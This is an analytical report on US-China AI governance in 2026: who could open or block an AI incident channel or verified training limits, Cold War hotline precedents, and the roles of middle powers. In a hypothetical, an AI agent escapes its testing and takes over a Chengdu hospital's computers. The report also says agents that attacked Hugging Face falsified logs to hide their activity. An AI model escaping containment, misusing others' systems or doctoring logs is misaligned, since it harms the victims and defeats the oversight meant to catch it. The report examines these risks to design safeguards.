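The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies have little reason to fear a channel for civilian accidents, but they could lose a lot from inspections. They run the military data centres that an inspector would want to see, and senators would ask for their opinion before approving any limit. They are also gaining influence over how the government evaluates AI models. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI* cites a *Washington Post* report that intelligence agencies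 had sought a greater role in evaluating the most advanced models. If they get that role, many of the officials who best understand a model's ability to attack computers will work for agencies reluctant to tell Beijing anything.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the White House AI task force, also called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says the task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members.

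According to Politico's account of the charter, relayed by the Croatian broadcaster N1 in *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, the Force must find ways for the government and private companies to prepare better for AI threats to the country. It must also report on dangers to civil liberties, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Force has also asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks, including how well developers control their models.

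The Force can recommend new rules but can't impose them. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter raises the question of whether companies should be legally required to report breaches to the government. Only the member agencies, using their existing powers, or a new law could create that requirement. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that Congress never authorised the Force. The Force's 120 days end in February, when Wiles can extend its work, give it to another agency or let it lapse.

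The reported parts of the charter concern threats at home, while Bessent handles China. The two jobs overlap on the incident channel. Michael is building the system through which companies will report incidents, and Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the White House accord, according to Stan. Even after a company reports an incident, Bessent could warn Beijing only if Clayton and the intelligence agencies were willing to share the information.

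The Justice Department has a similarly named body, the Super Intelligence Task Force. The department announced it on 5 November to deal with foreign governments and criminals who tamper with or misuse American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). *The Task Force Is Real* (2026), from the newsletter The White Rabbit Report, says it has also absorbed the lawyers the department had assigned to challenge state AI laws. The task force works with Clayton but prosecutes and litigates instead of making policy for the whole government.

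### What a president can do alone

Trump can open an incident channel, give orders to the armed forces and change most chip controls without asking Congress.

The president might be able to make AI companies report to the government. In 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to order developers to disclose their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, before any court had ruled on whether the law allowed such a requirement.

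A binding limit on training would be much harder to impose by decree. Companies would probably sue, and the government would need money for inspections and the legal authority to let foreign inspectors into private buildings. A president who wanted Congress behind the agreement could submit it to the Senate as a treaty or ask both chambers to pass an ordinary law approving it. Richard Nixon chose an ordinary law in 1972 for his interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles.

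Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, a president can't commit the United States to a militarily significant limit on its forces or weapons except through a treaty or a law. Nobody has tested whether a cap on AI training would count as such a limit. It would be more likely to count if it covered the Pentagon's data centres.

### What the Democratic gains change

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, taking seven Senate seats from Republicans (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). An AI treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so either party could block it. If every senator voted, a treaty supported by all 56 Democrats would still need 11 Republicans, and one that all 44 Republicans supported out of loyalty to Trump would need 23 Democrats. An ordinary law supported by all 56 Democrats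 would need four Republicans to get past a filibuster.

From January, the Democrats will run the committees and decide what comes to a vote. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) expects them to have more power to scrutinise the administration, challenge its nominees and block parts of its programme. They can call Bessent to explain what he has promised China, but they can't negotiate in his place.

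The Democrats' victory could make some AI agreements easier to reach. Many Democrats want stricter laws for AI companies, which would make American promises more believable. But William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that the Democrats are also signalling that they will press for strict controls on advanced chips. A deal in which China accepted inspections in return for chips would therefore face more opposition in the new Congress.

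Republicans are suspicious as well. Senator John Kennedy wants Lutnick to explain his department's approvals to the Senate, and Lutnick has reportedly agreed to testify before the Banking Committee on 10 December, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*. Yang says Beijing senses "a storm coming".

Congress can also restrict small, technical forms of cooperation by refusing to fund them. Since 2011, a clause in its spending laws has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special clearance. A similar clause could hamper an incident channel, even one set up without a Senate vote.

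### Xi and the Party commissions

Xi Jinping leads the Communist Party, the state and the armed forces, and China's legislature is unlikely to vote down an agreement he wants. He also treats relations with the United States as his personal responsibility. He told Trump in Shenzhen that diplomacy between heads of state was irreplaceable, according to the Chinese account quoted in HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a compilation of other outlets' reports.

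Chinese officials still bargain with one another over policy. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg showed that ministries of equal rank could not give one another orders, so they made policy through long negotiations. Xi has since moved many decisions to the Party's central commissions, small groups of senior leaders who set policy for the ministries. He chairs the commissions on foreign affairs, national security and cyberspace. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang has headed the commission on science and technology, which the Party created in 2023.

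AI falls under all four commissions. A warning about a runaway agent could fall to the cyberspace or national security commission, and a limit on training would also affect science policy. When the commissions' interests conflict, Xi is probably the only person who can settle it, and he has many other things to decide.

Bessent's counterpart is He Lifeng, the vice premier who handles economic talks with the United States. A Foreign Ministry official led the Chinese delegation when the Biden administration held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. He Lifeng is more senior than that official and can discuss AI alongside trade. But he doesn't run the offices that supervise AI companies, and he has no authority over the armed forces.

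### The ministries, the military and the institutes

The Foreign Ministry states China's positions and would draft much of any agreement, but it has little control over technology. Foreign Minister Wang Yi has more influence than his ministry because he also belongs to the Politburo, the Party's group of about two dozen top leaders.

The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, decides which AI services companies may offer to the public. It shares its staff with the office of the Party's cyberspace commission, so it has more influence than an ordinary regulator. It would be an obvious choice to collect incident reports from Chinese developers, although its experience is mostly with the content that models produce.

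The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology would matter more for a limit on training, since it oversees the chip, telecommunications and software industries. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, guides where companies build large data centres. The Ministry of Science and Technology supports research but lost some of its responsibilities in the 2023 reorganisation that created the Party's science commission. These bodies have spent years helping Chinese companies get more computing power, and under a cap they would have to restrict it instead.

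The People's Liberation Army answers to the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, not to the civilian government, so Xi can promise inspectors access to the army's data centres but no minister can. He has removed several of the commission's senior generals since 2023, so officers seem unlikely to defy him openly. They could still tell him that inspections would expose military secrets, and he would have few independent ways to check.

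State-linked research institutes provide ideas and contacts. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in 2025, brings together universities and laboratories, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents China at meetings with foreign safety institutes. Its members can explain a test to American scientists but can't commit the government to using it. But some experts speak to the leadership directly. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, an engineer at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured the Politburo on AI.

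If China signed a treaty, the Standing Committee of its legislature would normally have to ratify it. The committee is very unlikely to reject anything the Party leadership supports, but the leadership can leave a treaty unratified for decades. China and the United States both signed the treaty banning nuclear tests in 1996. The US Senate rejected it in a public vote three years later, 51 to 48. China has not ratified it either, and its legislature has never voted on it.

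### What outsiders don't know

Outsiders can't say with confidence which of these Chinese offices decides on AI. The commissions rarely publish their discussions or full membership, so foreign analysts rely on titles, seating at meetings and state media reports. These sources show who attends meetings more reliably than who influences decisions.

It is unclear which office would answer the incident channel. The Cyberspace Administration, the security services and the industry ministry all have a claim. It is also unclear whether He Lifeng can order them to share information or has to ask Xi each time.

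Bessent announced the understanding on military decisions, but China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Outsiders don't know whether Chinese commanders helped shape the understanding, or whether anyone has told them to change their plans.

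On the American side, too, nobody has explained publicly who would decide whether to send Beijing a warning, or what would happen if Clayton wanted to keep an incident secret and Bessent wanted to share it.

### Who could deliver or block an agreement

| Office | Incident channel | Verified limits on training |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | Can open or close it alone | Can agree to them, but needs Congress to bind companies securely |
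| Treasury | Negotiates it | Could negotiate them |
| Commerce | Could help assess incidents through CAISSI | Would have to trace chips, and could delay |
| Super Intelligence Force | Is building the system that would supply warnings | Can only advise, and may no longer exist |
| Defence and intelligence agencies | Can keep incidents secret | Could resist inspections and turn senators against them |
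| Congress | Could cut off the money | Must pass laws; 34 senators can stop a treaty |
| Xi | Can open or close it alone | Can accept or refuse them |
| Chinese regulators and ministries | Would collect warnings, and could hold them back | Would have to trace chips and restrain companies |
| Chinese military | Can keep incidents secret | Could advise Xi against inspections; its influence is unknown |

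The two presidents have already given the most important approval for an incident channel. Bessent and He Lifeng can do the rest if Michael's reporting system works and a Chinese office does the same job. An official could still make the channel useless by failing to pass on a warning. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, but his counterpart declined the call. A working telephone line didn't help without political permission to use it. Trump and Xi could reduce that risk by deciding beforehand which incidents officials must report without asking permission.

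Far more people could block verified limits. Bessent and He could draft them, but only Trump and Xi could overrule armed forces that wanted to keep inspectors out. Trump would then need the votes of senators from both parties, some of whom are investigating his administration over chips. Xi faces no such vote, so Beijing might reasonably ask for proof that Washington can ratify a deal before revealing how much it would concede.

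The two leaders also have different amounts of time. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Trump leaves office in January 2029, while China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018. An incident channel could be running well before Trump leaves, but a treaty on training limits that took three years to negotiate and ratify would need his successor's support.

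## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

The incident channel came out of three years of talks that began under President Joe Biden, lapsed when Trump returned to office and resumed in 2026. The two governments have published their own summaries of these meetings instead of signing a joint text on AI, and the summaries don't always match.

| Date and place | What they agreed | Form | What they left open |
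|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, Woodside | Officials should discuss the risks of AI | Separate summaries | Almost everything else |
| May 2024, Geneva | Nothing | Separate statements | Whether to meet again |
| November 2024, Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Separate summaries | AI's role in the rest of the nuclear system; any way to check |
| May 2026, Beijing | The governments should start a dialogue on AI | Not in the American fact sheet | Date and agenda |
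| September 2026, Washington | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and an incident channel | Separate summaries with similar wording | Which incidents count, what to share and when the channel opens |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | According to Bessent, humans should take part in major military decisions | Spoken only | Definitions, and China's public confirmation |

### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed to seriously want an emergency hotline for AI, but the presidents agreed only that their officials should talk about AI.

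The officials met in Geneva six months later. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to US export controls. The meeting produced no agreement, and Biden left office without a second round.

Two American officials explain the Chinese reaction differently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Beijing suspected a trap but also sincerely found extreme risks abstract, because Chinese companies were busy putting AI into factories and robots. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts the Chinese side was that uninterested in the most advanced AI or that unaware of its dangers. If Sullivan is right, an alarming model or a bad accident could change Beijing's mind, but if the Chinese officials were instead bargaining, they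 would want something in return regardless of the evidence.

In November 2024, after Trump won the election, Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes the agreement. Command and control also includes the sensors that detect a launch, the software that interprets their data and the links that carry orders. A country could use AI in all of these and still leave the final decision to a person, who might have ten minutes to decide whether the software was right.

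The understanding changed little for Washington, since American policy already required a human to make that decision. It gave neither country a way to check on the other. Sullivan still valued it as "a breaking of the seal", because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit

Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but he says it showed little interest. That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had led to quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel. Remler says many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair", because they lacked the computing power to compete.

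Shared alarm didn't produce much support for an agreement. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, saw almost no support among US policymakers for formal talks on AI governance, because they thought the winner of the AI race would take everything. A month before the summit, the White House had also accused Chinese actors of copying American models on an industrial scale, but didn't accuse the Chinese government of approving it.

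Trump and Xi met in Beijing from 13 to 15 May and agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) doesn't mention AI, though it lists 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm exports and the return of American beef. The presidents also created a Board of Trade, which covers only "non-sensitive goods" and therefore leaves out the most advanced chips.

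*China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit and finds that Washington emphasized deals while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) is more hopeful about AI, crediting the summit with moving the subject into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two countries.

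### The Washington summit

The United States and China held the first AI dialogue of Trump's presidency in September, as part of their trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry announced it on 24 September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent had proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials a few days earlier, and the presidents approved it during Xi's visit to Washington that week.

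Audiences in each country heard that the other side needed the talks more. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the American interest to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead by at least a year and perhaps two, a longer lead than the seven to nine months that independent estimates suggest.

The official accounts of the summit's results on AI are nearly identical. The White House text, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), sets up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a channel for SI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports the same two results but uses "AI" instead of "SI". In both accounts, the governments promise another exchange, "by November 2026" in the American text and in November in the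 Chinese report.

Both texts are very short. The Greek technology site InfoCom points out that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and didn't say which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other (*ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

China's foreign ministry also said the two countries would sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. This would be separate from the AI safety channel, but officers could presumably use it if an autonomous weapon behaved unexpectedly.

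Trump tried to keep expectations low. Before the summit, he wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Afterwards, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. The channel doesn't require him to slow down or share a model. But a useful warning about an escaped agent would reveal something about what American agents can do, so Bessent may have little freedom to decide what a warning includes.

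### Whether the November round took place

Officials may have held the promised November round, but no public confirmation had appeared by 4 December. Many people had expected it to coincide with the Shenzhen summit on 18 and 19 November. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi's meeting there would advance the dialogue, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

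The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two governments had settled on 27 November for their AI dialogue, and that their teams were working out the agenda and participants, partly online and partly in person. No second source confirms the date. The same article says that in September the two sides had promised only to meet again in the fourth quarter.

On 24 November, the Chinese business outlet Caixin published Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). A caption in it still described the next dialogue as due that month, so the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen apparently didn't count as that dialogue. In September, China's commerce ministry disclosed the first dialogue within days of it, so the longer both governments say nothing about a meeting on 27 November, the more likely it is that they postponed it. They could also have met and found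 nothing they wanted to announce.

### Shenzhen and military decisions

Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. He described it in three ways, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and no major operation should be launched without a human.

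These versions would restrict an army differently. Suppose a general approves an attack by a thousand drones, which then choose their own targets. The attack satisfies Bessent's last version because a human launched it. It breaks the first version if each choice of target is a military decision, and whether it breaks the second depends on how much the general's approval covers. The negotiators would have had to choose one version if they had put it in writing.

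The Chinese account doesn't settle whether Xi accepted an understanding on military decisions. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. He had used almost the same words at the White House in September, before anyone mentioned such an understanding, so they are poor evidence that he accepted one in November. They don't contradict Bessent either, because Xi may have agreed in private to something his government preferred not to publish.

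Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than their enemies. He fears that under the pressure of war, commanders will rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for people. He also thinks researchers lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, the US and Chinese militaries would struggle to write useful limits even if their leaders told them to.

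Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration the same day. It repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but sets no timetable. Putin said that nobody would have to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Greek news site Newsbomb published the full text and noted that it leaves out AI (*«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»*, 2026). An added sentence on AI could have extended the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons to Russia, which has more of them than China.

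### What should trigger a warning

The incident channel is the closest of these results to practical use, but officials still have to design nearly all of it. In early October, 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, published *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post that drew on conversations with people involved in the Chinese negotiations. The account said the two governments should decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one of them fails to report. Neither government's September summary addresses any of these questions.

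Triolo and Chan's suggested triggers, unauthorised access and serious harm, are both based on what an AI system has done. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution separates incidents by cause. She told VOA that some would be accidents or unexpected behaviour during AI research, while others would be deliberate attacks using AI. If either kind affected the control of nuclear weapons or something equally critical, she would want the message to reach both leaders quickly.

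The cause also affects who can send the message. The government where the developer is based may know what happened after an accident and can warn the other, but it may know nothing about an attack by criminals who downloaded a model. The channel should therefore carry questions as well as warnings. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times, points out that it's unclear how either government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents wasn't a deliberate attack.

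A rough calculation shows how much a warning could help. Suppose Beijing discovers an American agent in a Chinese network and thinks there is a 30% chance that Washington sent it. Suppose also that Washington would promptly warn Beijing of 90% of accidents and send a false warning to disguise 30% of attacks. If a warning arrives, the chance that Washington sent the agent falls to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.63), or 12.5%. If none arrives, it rises to 0.21/(0.21 + 0.07), or 75%.

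Silence is more alarming when the channel usually works well. If Washington heard of only 40% of accidents in time to report them, silence would raise Beijing's estimate only from 30% to 33%, but a warning would lower it only to 24%. The two governments should therefore tell each other how well companies report to them, because Beijing could otherwise mistake a company's delay for a sign of war.

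A warning is also more convincing if an attacker wouldn't want to send it. Any attacker could say "this was an accident," but sending a list of the accounts the agent has taken over, with instructions for locking it out, would ruin a real attack.

### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a Saturday. The agent escapes and enters the network of a large hospital in Chengdu, in western China, to use the hospital's computers. The appointment system slows down, but nobody is hurt.

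The Chinese government might well learn of the incident before the US government does. If the hospital counts as critical infrastructure and the incident as serious, Chinese rules require the hospital to report it within an hour. The company may not have noticed anything, and it has no general legal duty to tell the federal government if it has. California's law might not apply to an intrusion that injured nobody. If it did, the company would report to the state, perhaps days later.

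The first message would probably be a question from Beijing, with the times of the intrusion and the network addresses the agent used. American technical staff would have to work out which company was responsible. They would need a current list of people at each developer who can be reached on weekends and have the authority to shut down a test. The two governments could prepare such lists now, without agreeing on anything else.

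American officials would have to reply in stages. Within an hour or so, they could confirm that they had received the message and were contacting companies. They shouldn't assure Beijing that no American agency was behind the intrusion unless the intelligence agencies had told them so, because Beijing wouldn't trust their later messages after a false denial. Once a company recognised its agent, officials could tell Beijing whether the agent was still running, which accounts it had used and how the hospital could block it. They could take a few days to explain the cause.

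Early details might also be wrong. According to VOA, the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so a company that relied on its own records could unknowingly send a false warning. Each message should separate what the company believes from what someone else, such as the internet provider that carried the traffic, has checked.

Under Chan's threshold, Washington might not have to send anything until the hospital was in serious trouble, which would be too late to help the patients. For hospitals and power grids, the governments would do better to set the threshold by the harm an agent could do if it stayed, though this would produce more false alarms.

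The reverse case would be harder. If a Chinese AI agent entered the computer systems of a hospital in Ohio and did little damage, its developer might have no duty to tell the Chinese government. If someone had downloaded a Chinese model and was running it on rented computers in a third country, the Chinese government could truthfully say that it did not know who was responsible, but the US government might not believe it.

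### How to protect secrets

Triolo thinks the channel's lifespan will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. In the hospital case, a full explanation could reveal to Beijing how capable an unreleased American model is and which software flaw it used to get in. If nobody else knew of that flaw, spies in either country could exploit it elsewhere before the software's maker fixed it. Asking would be risky for Beijing too, because its question would show Washington how well a Chinese hospital can detect intruders.

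The staff could limit this by sending only what the recipient needs to respond. The hospital needs to know which connections to cut and which passwords to change, but not how well the model did on its other tests. The company could report the flaw directly to the software's maker, who would repair it for everyone. The governments could agree that a warning is not an admission of legal fault and that neither will publish the other's messages. Without such an agreement, companies would have good reason to let their lawyers delay every report.

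These rules would not settle what to do if an intelligence agency was already using the same flaw to spy on China. The agency would want to keep the warning vague or stop it altogether, so the president would have to decide in advance whether protecting the channel mattered more than the spying.

### The 1963 hotline and the 1972 agreement at sea

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long message from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took almost 12 hours to reach President John F. Kennedy in readable form. In June 1963, the two governments signed a memorandum to create a direct line. It used teleprinters instead of telephones because written messages would give leaders more time to think and be harder to misunderstand.

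The memorandum specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end. The line opened on 30 August 1963, 71 days after the signing. It has been 70 days since the Washington summit ended, and neither government has announced who will answer the AI channel.

The hotline's designers also encrypted messages with one-time tapes, random keys that operators used once and then destroyed. The method was well known and very secure, so neither country had to show the other its own secret codes. An AI channel could likewise use formats and security tools that both sides already know.

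The memorandum set no rules on what the leaders had to tell each other. In June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying toward a US ship that Israeli forces had attacked. He wanted Moscow to know that the aircraft weren't joining the war. In the hospital case, Washington would also be explaining something that looked hostile, but Johnson at least knew what his own aircraft were doing.

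Washington and Moscow did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon. The September text on AI resembles the 1963 memorandum without the technical details, while the request in the Chinese post from October is closer to the 1971 agreement.

The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement went further by changing how the American and Soviet navies behaved. Their ships had been following and harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to stay clear of each other's formations, use agreed signals and stop aiming weapons at the other side in mock attacks. Naval officers met every year, largely out of public view, to review incidents. Serious incidents became less common, and the meetings continued even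 after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

The agreement didn't limit how many ships either country could build, which is one reason both navies could accept it. A similar agreement on AI could regulate dangerous behaviour without restricting the race itself. For example, governments might require companies to keep agents off the open internet while testing their ability to hack, and to mark the agents' traffic so that a victim could identify its source. Experts from both countries could review each year's accidents.

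But an admiral can give orders to a captain, whereas the American government would have to get private companies to follow the rules. Warships are also easier to identify than AI agents, which can hide their origin. A spy agency could even imitate a company's marking to make an attack look like an accident.

### The limit of what is possible, or a beginning

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still sees some value in the dialogue for building confidence and helping each government understand the risks.

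Sisson is more optimistic. She didn't expect a breakthrough in November, but she thought even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation. Abiri's commentary in Caixin proposes that the two countries next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent has a similar plan, to exchange methods for testing models before release. Exchanging methods needs no new law, but a shared testing requirement would, because Washington can't currently require those tests.

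Events in 2026 support parts of both views. Trump and Xi have met three times, and each meeting added something on AI, at least by one side's account. The latest addition is the vaguest, and none of them limits the development of more capable models. According to The Straits Times, Chan thinks Trump is more willing to allow the talks because he is confident in the American lead. If that lead shrank, he might become less willing to talk just as both countries had more to fear.

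The Cold War is only a partly encouraging precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests within seven weeks of the hotline memorandum, but the hotline probably didn't cause this. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet leaders, who were then ready to sign several agreements. If AI follows the same pattern, a serious accident would do more than a working hotline to make limits on AI possible, although the hotline might help keep the accident from getting worse.

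A 2015 agreement between Washington and Beijing on hacking is a less encouraging precedent. Xi and Barack Obama promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets for their companies, and they set up a dialogue between ministers and a hotline for cybercrime cases. The United States later accused China of breaking the promise, and the dialogue faded after 2017. The Los Angeles Times reports that officials in Washington now think those negotiations put American companies at a disadvantage. The AI channel is less vulnerable to that kind of failure as long as it carries only warnings, because either government could stop using it without having given up anything important.

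Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade may take up much of their time, because their tariff truce runs only until 10 January, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They could still improve the channel in a few minutes by naming the office that will answer at each end and setting a deadline for their officials to agree on what counts as an incident.

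## What other governments and international bodies can contribute

The United States and China can run an incident channel on their own, but a limit on training would need other governments to join. It would fail if chipmaking countries kept supplying states outside the agreement, or if a company could move a forbidden training run to a third country. A shared test needs fewer governments, though the two countries might want someone else to help run it.

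### What other states control

The states that supply chips and chipmaking equipment could do the most to enforce a training limit. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. Japanese companies sell chemicals and machines that chip factories around the world need. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines to China. In 2023, after pressure from Washington, the Netherlands and Japan also restricted exports of some less advanced equipment.

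So far these states have used their position alongside the United States. They would find it much harder to use that position against American companies, for instance to make the US government accept inspections. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a claim to decide where they are exported, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection.

Governments that act against China also risk economic harm. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving itself power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from the company's Chinese operations, carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch government suspended the order in November.

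Taiwan couldn't simply sign a UN treaty, because it isn't a UN member and Beijing considers it part of China. Negotiators have worked around its status before, letting it join the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". An AI agreement would need a similar arrangement, because inspectors could hardly count new chips without TSMC's records.

Pax Silica, the American-led group behind the San Francisco Declaration, already brings several of these states together. VOA's list of ten signatories includes Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands. A US official expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The signatories plan working groups, including one on security that could help trace chips. But China is outside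 the group and objects to exclusive groups of this kind, so it would probably not trust Pax Silica's findings about Chinese data centres.

Countries that host data centres can decide whether to admit inspectors. In 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. If 10 megawatts can run about 10,000 H100s, this site could run a million. At the speed assumed in the MIRI draft, a million H100s would complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in less than 12 days. A training limit that did not apply in the United Arab Emirates would therefore still allow very large training runs there.

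The Emirates can't freely exploit that loophole because they need American licences for the chips. Malaysia, another popular location, has required permits since July 2025 for re-exporting advanced American chips. The suspicions about Megaspeed, the Singapore company, suggest that inspectors would want to see local company records as well as buildings.

The European Union can threaten to bar unsafe models from its large market, but its leaders disagree about whether more is needed. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen signed a call in September to explore a new international institution. Less than three weeks later, her technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI systems, according to *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026).

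Britain's main asset is the expertise of its AI Security Institute, but the institute can lose access to models if Washington objects. The Trump administration asked companies including Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from it, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Washington dropped the request in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) takes this as a sign that the administration is softening toward international safety work. The reversal was a success for British diplomacy, but Washington can withdraw its permission again.

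| States | What they control | How they could help | How they could spoil an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea | Chips, memory, and the machines and materials for making them | Trace new chips and refuse to supply violators | Supply countries that stay outside |
| European Union | Access to a large market | Make safety tests a condition of sale | Accept models that fail the shared test |
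| Gulf states, Malaysia, Singapore | The territory where large data centres stand | Admit inspectors and open company records | Host training that others forbid |
| United Kingdom | Testing expertise | Check models for governments that can't | Give lenient verdicts |

### A coalition of middle powers

Middle powers are states other than the United States and China with enough wealth, expertise or supply-chain position to affect the outcome. About twenty of them and the European Commission endorsed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which Finland and Norway launched on 21 September.

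One set of proposals would have companies accept mandatory tests before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. Governments would coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members would also explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

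Signing committed governments to little, because the text creates no binding rule or agency and doesn't define its thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. Even so, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and India were not among the original signatories. The Netherlands was the only original signatory that is a major supplier in the chip industry. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed both this call and Washington's San Francisco Declaration, so they evidently don't think they have to choose between an American supply chain and international oversight.

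Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, would prefer a UN body like the IAEA, but he told Politico that the options should stay open so that people don't reject the idea merely because the UN is involved. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes that the G7 and G20 will take up the idea, since they are smaller and more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

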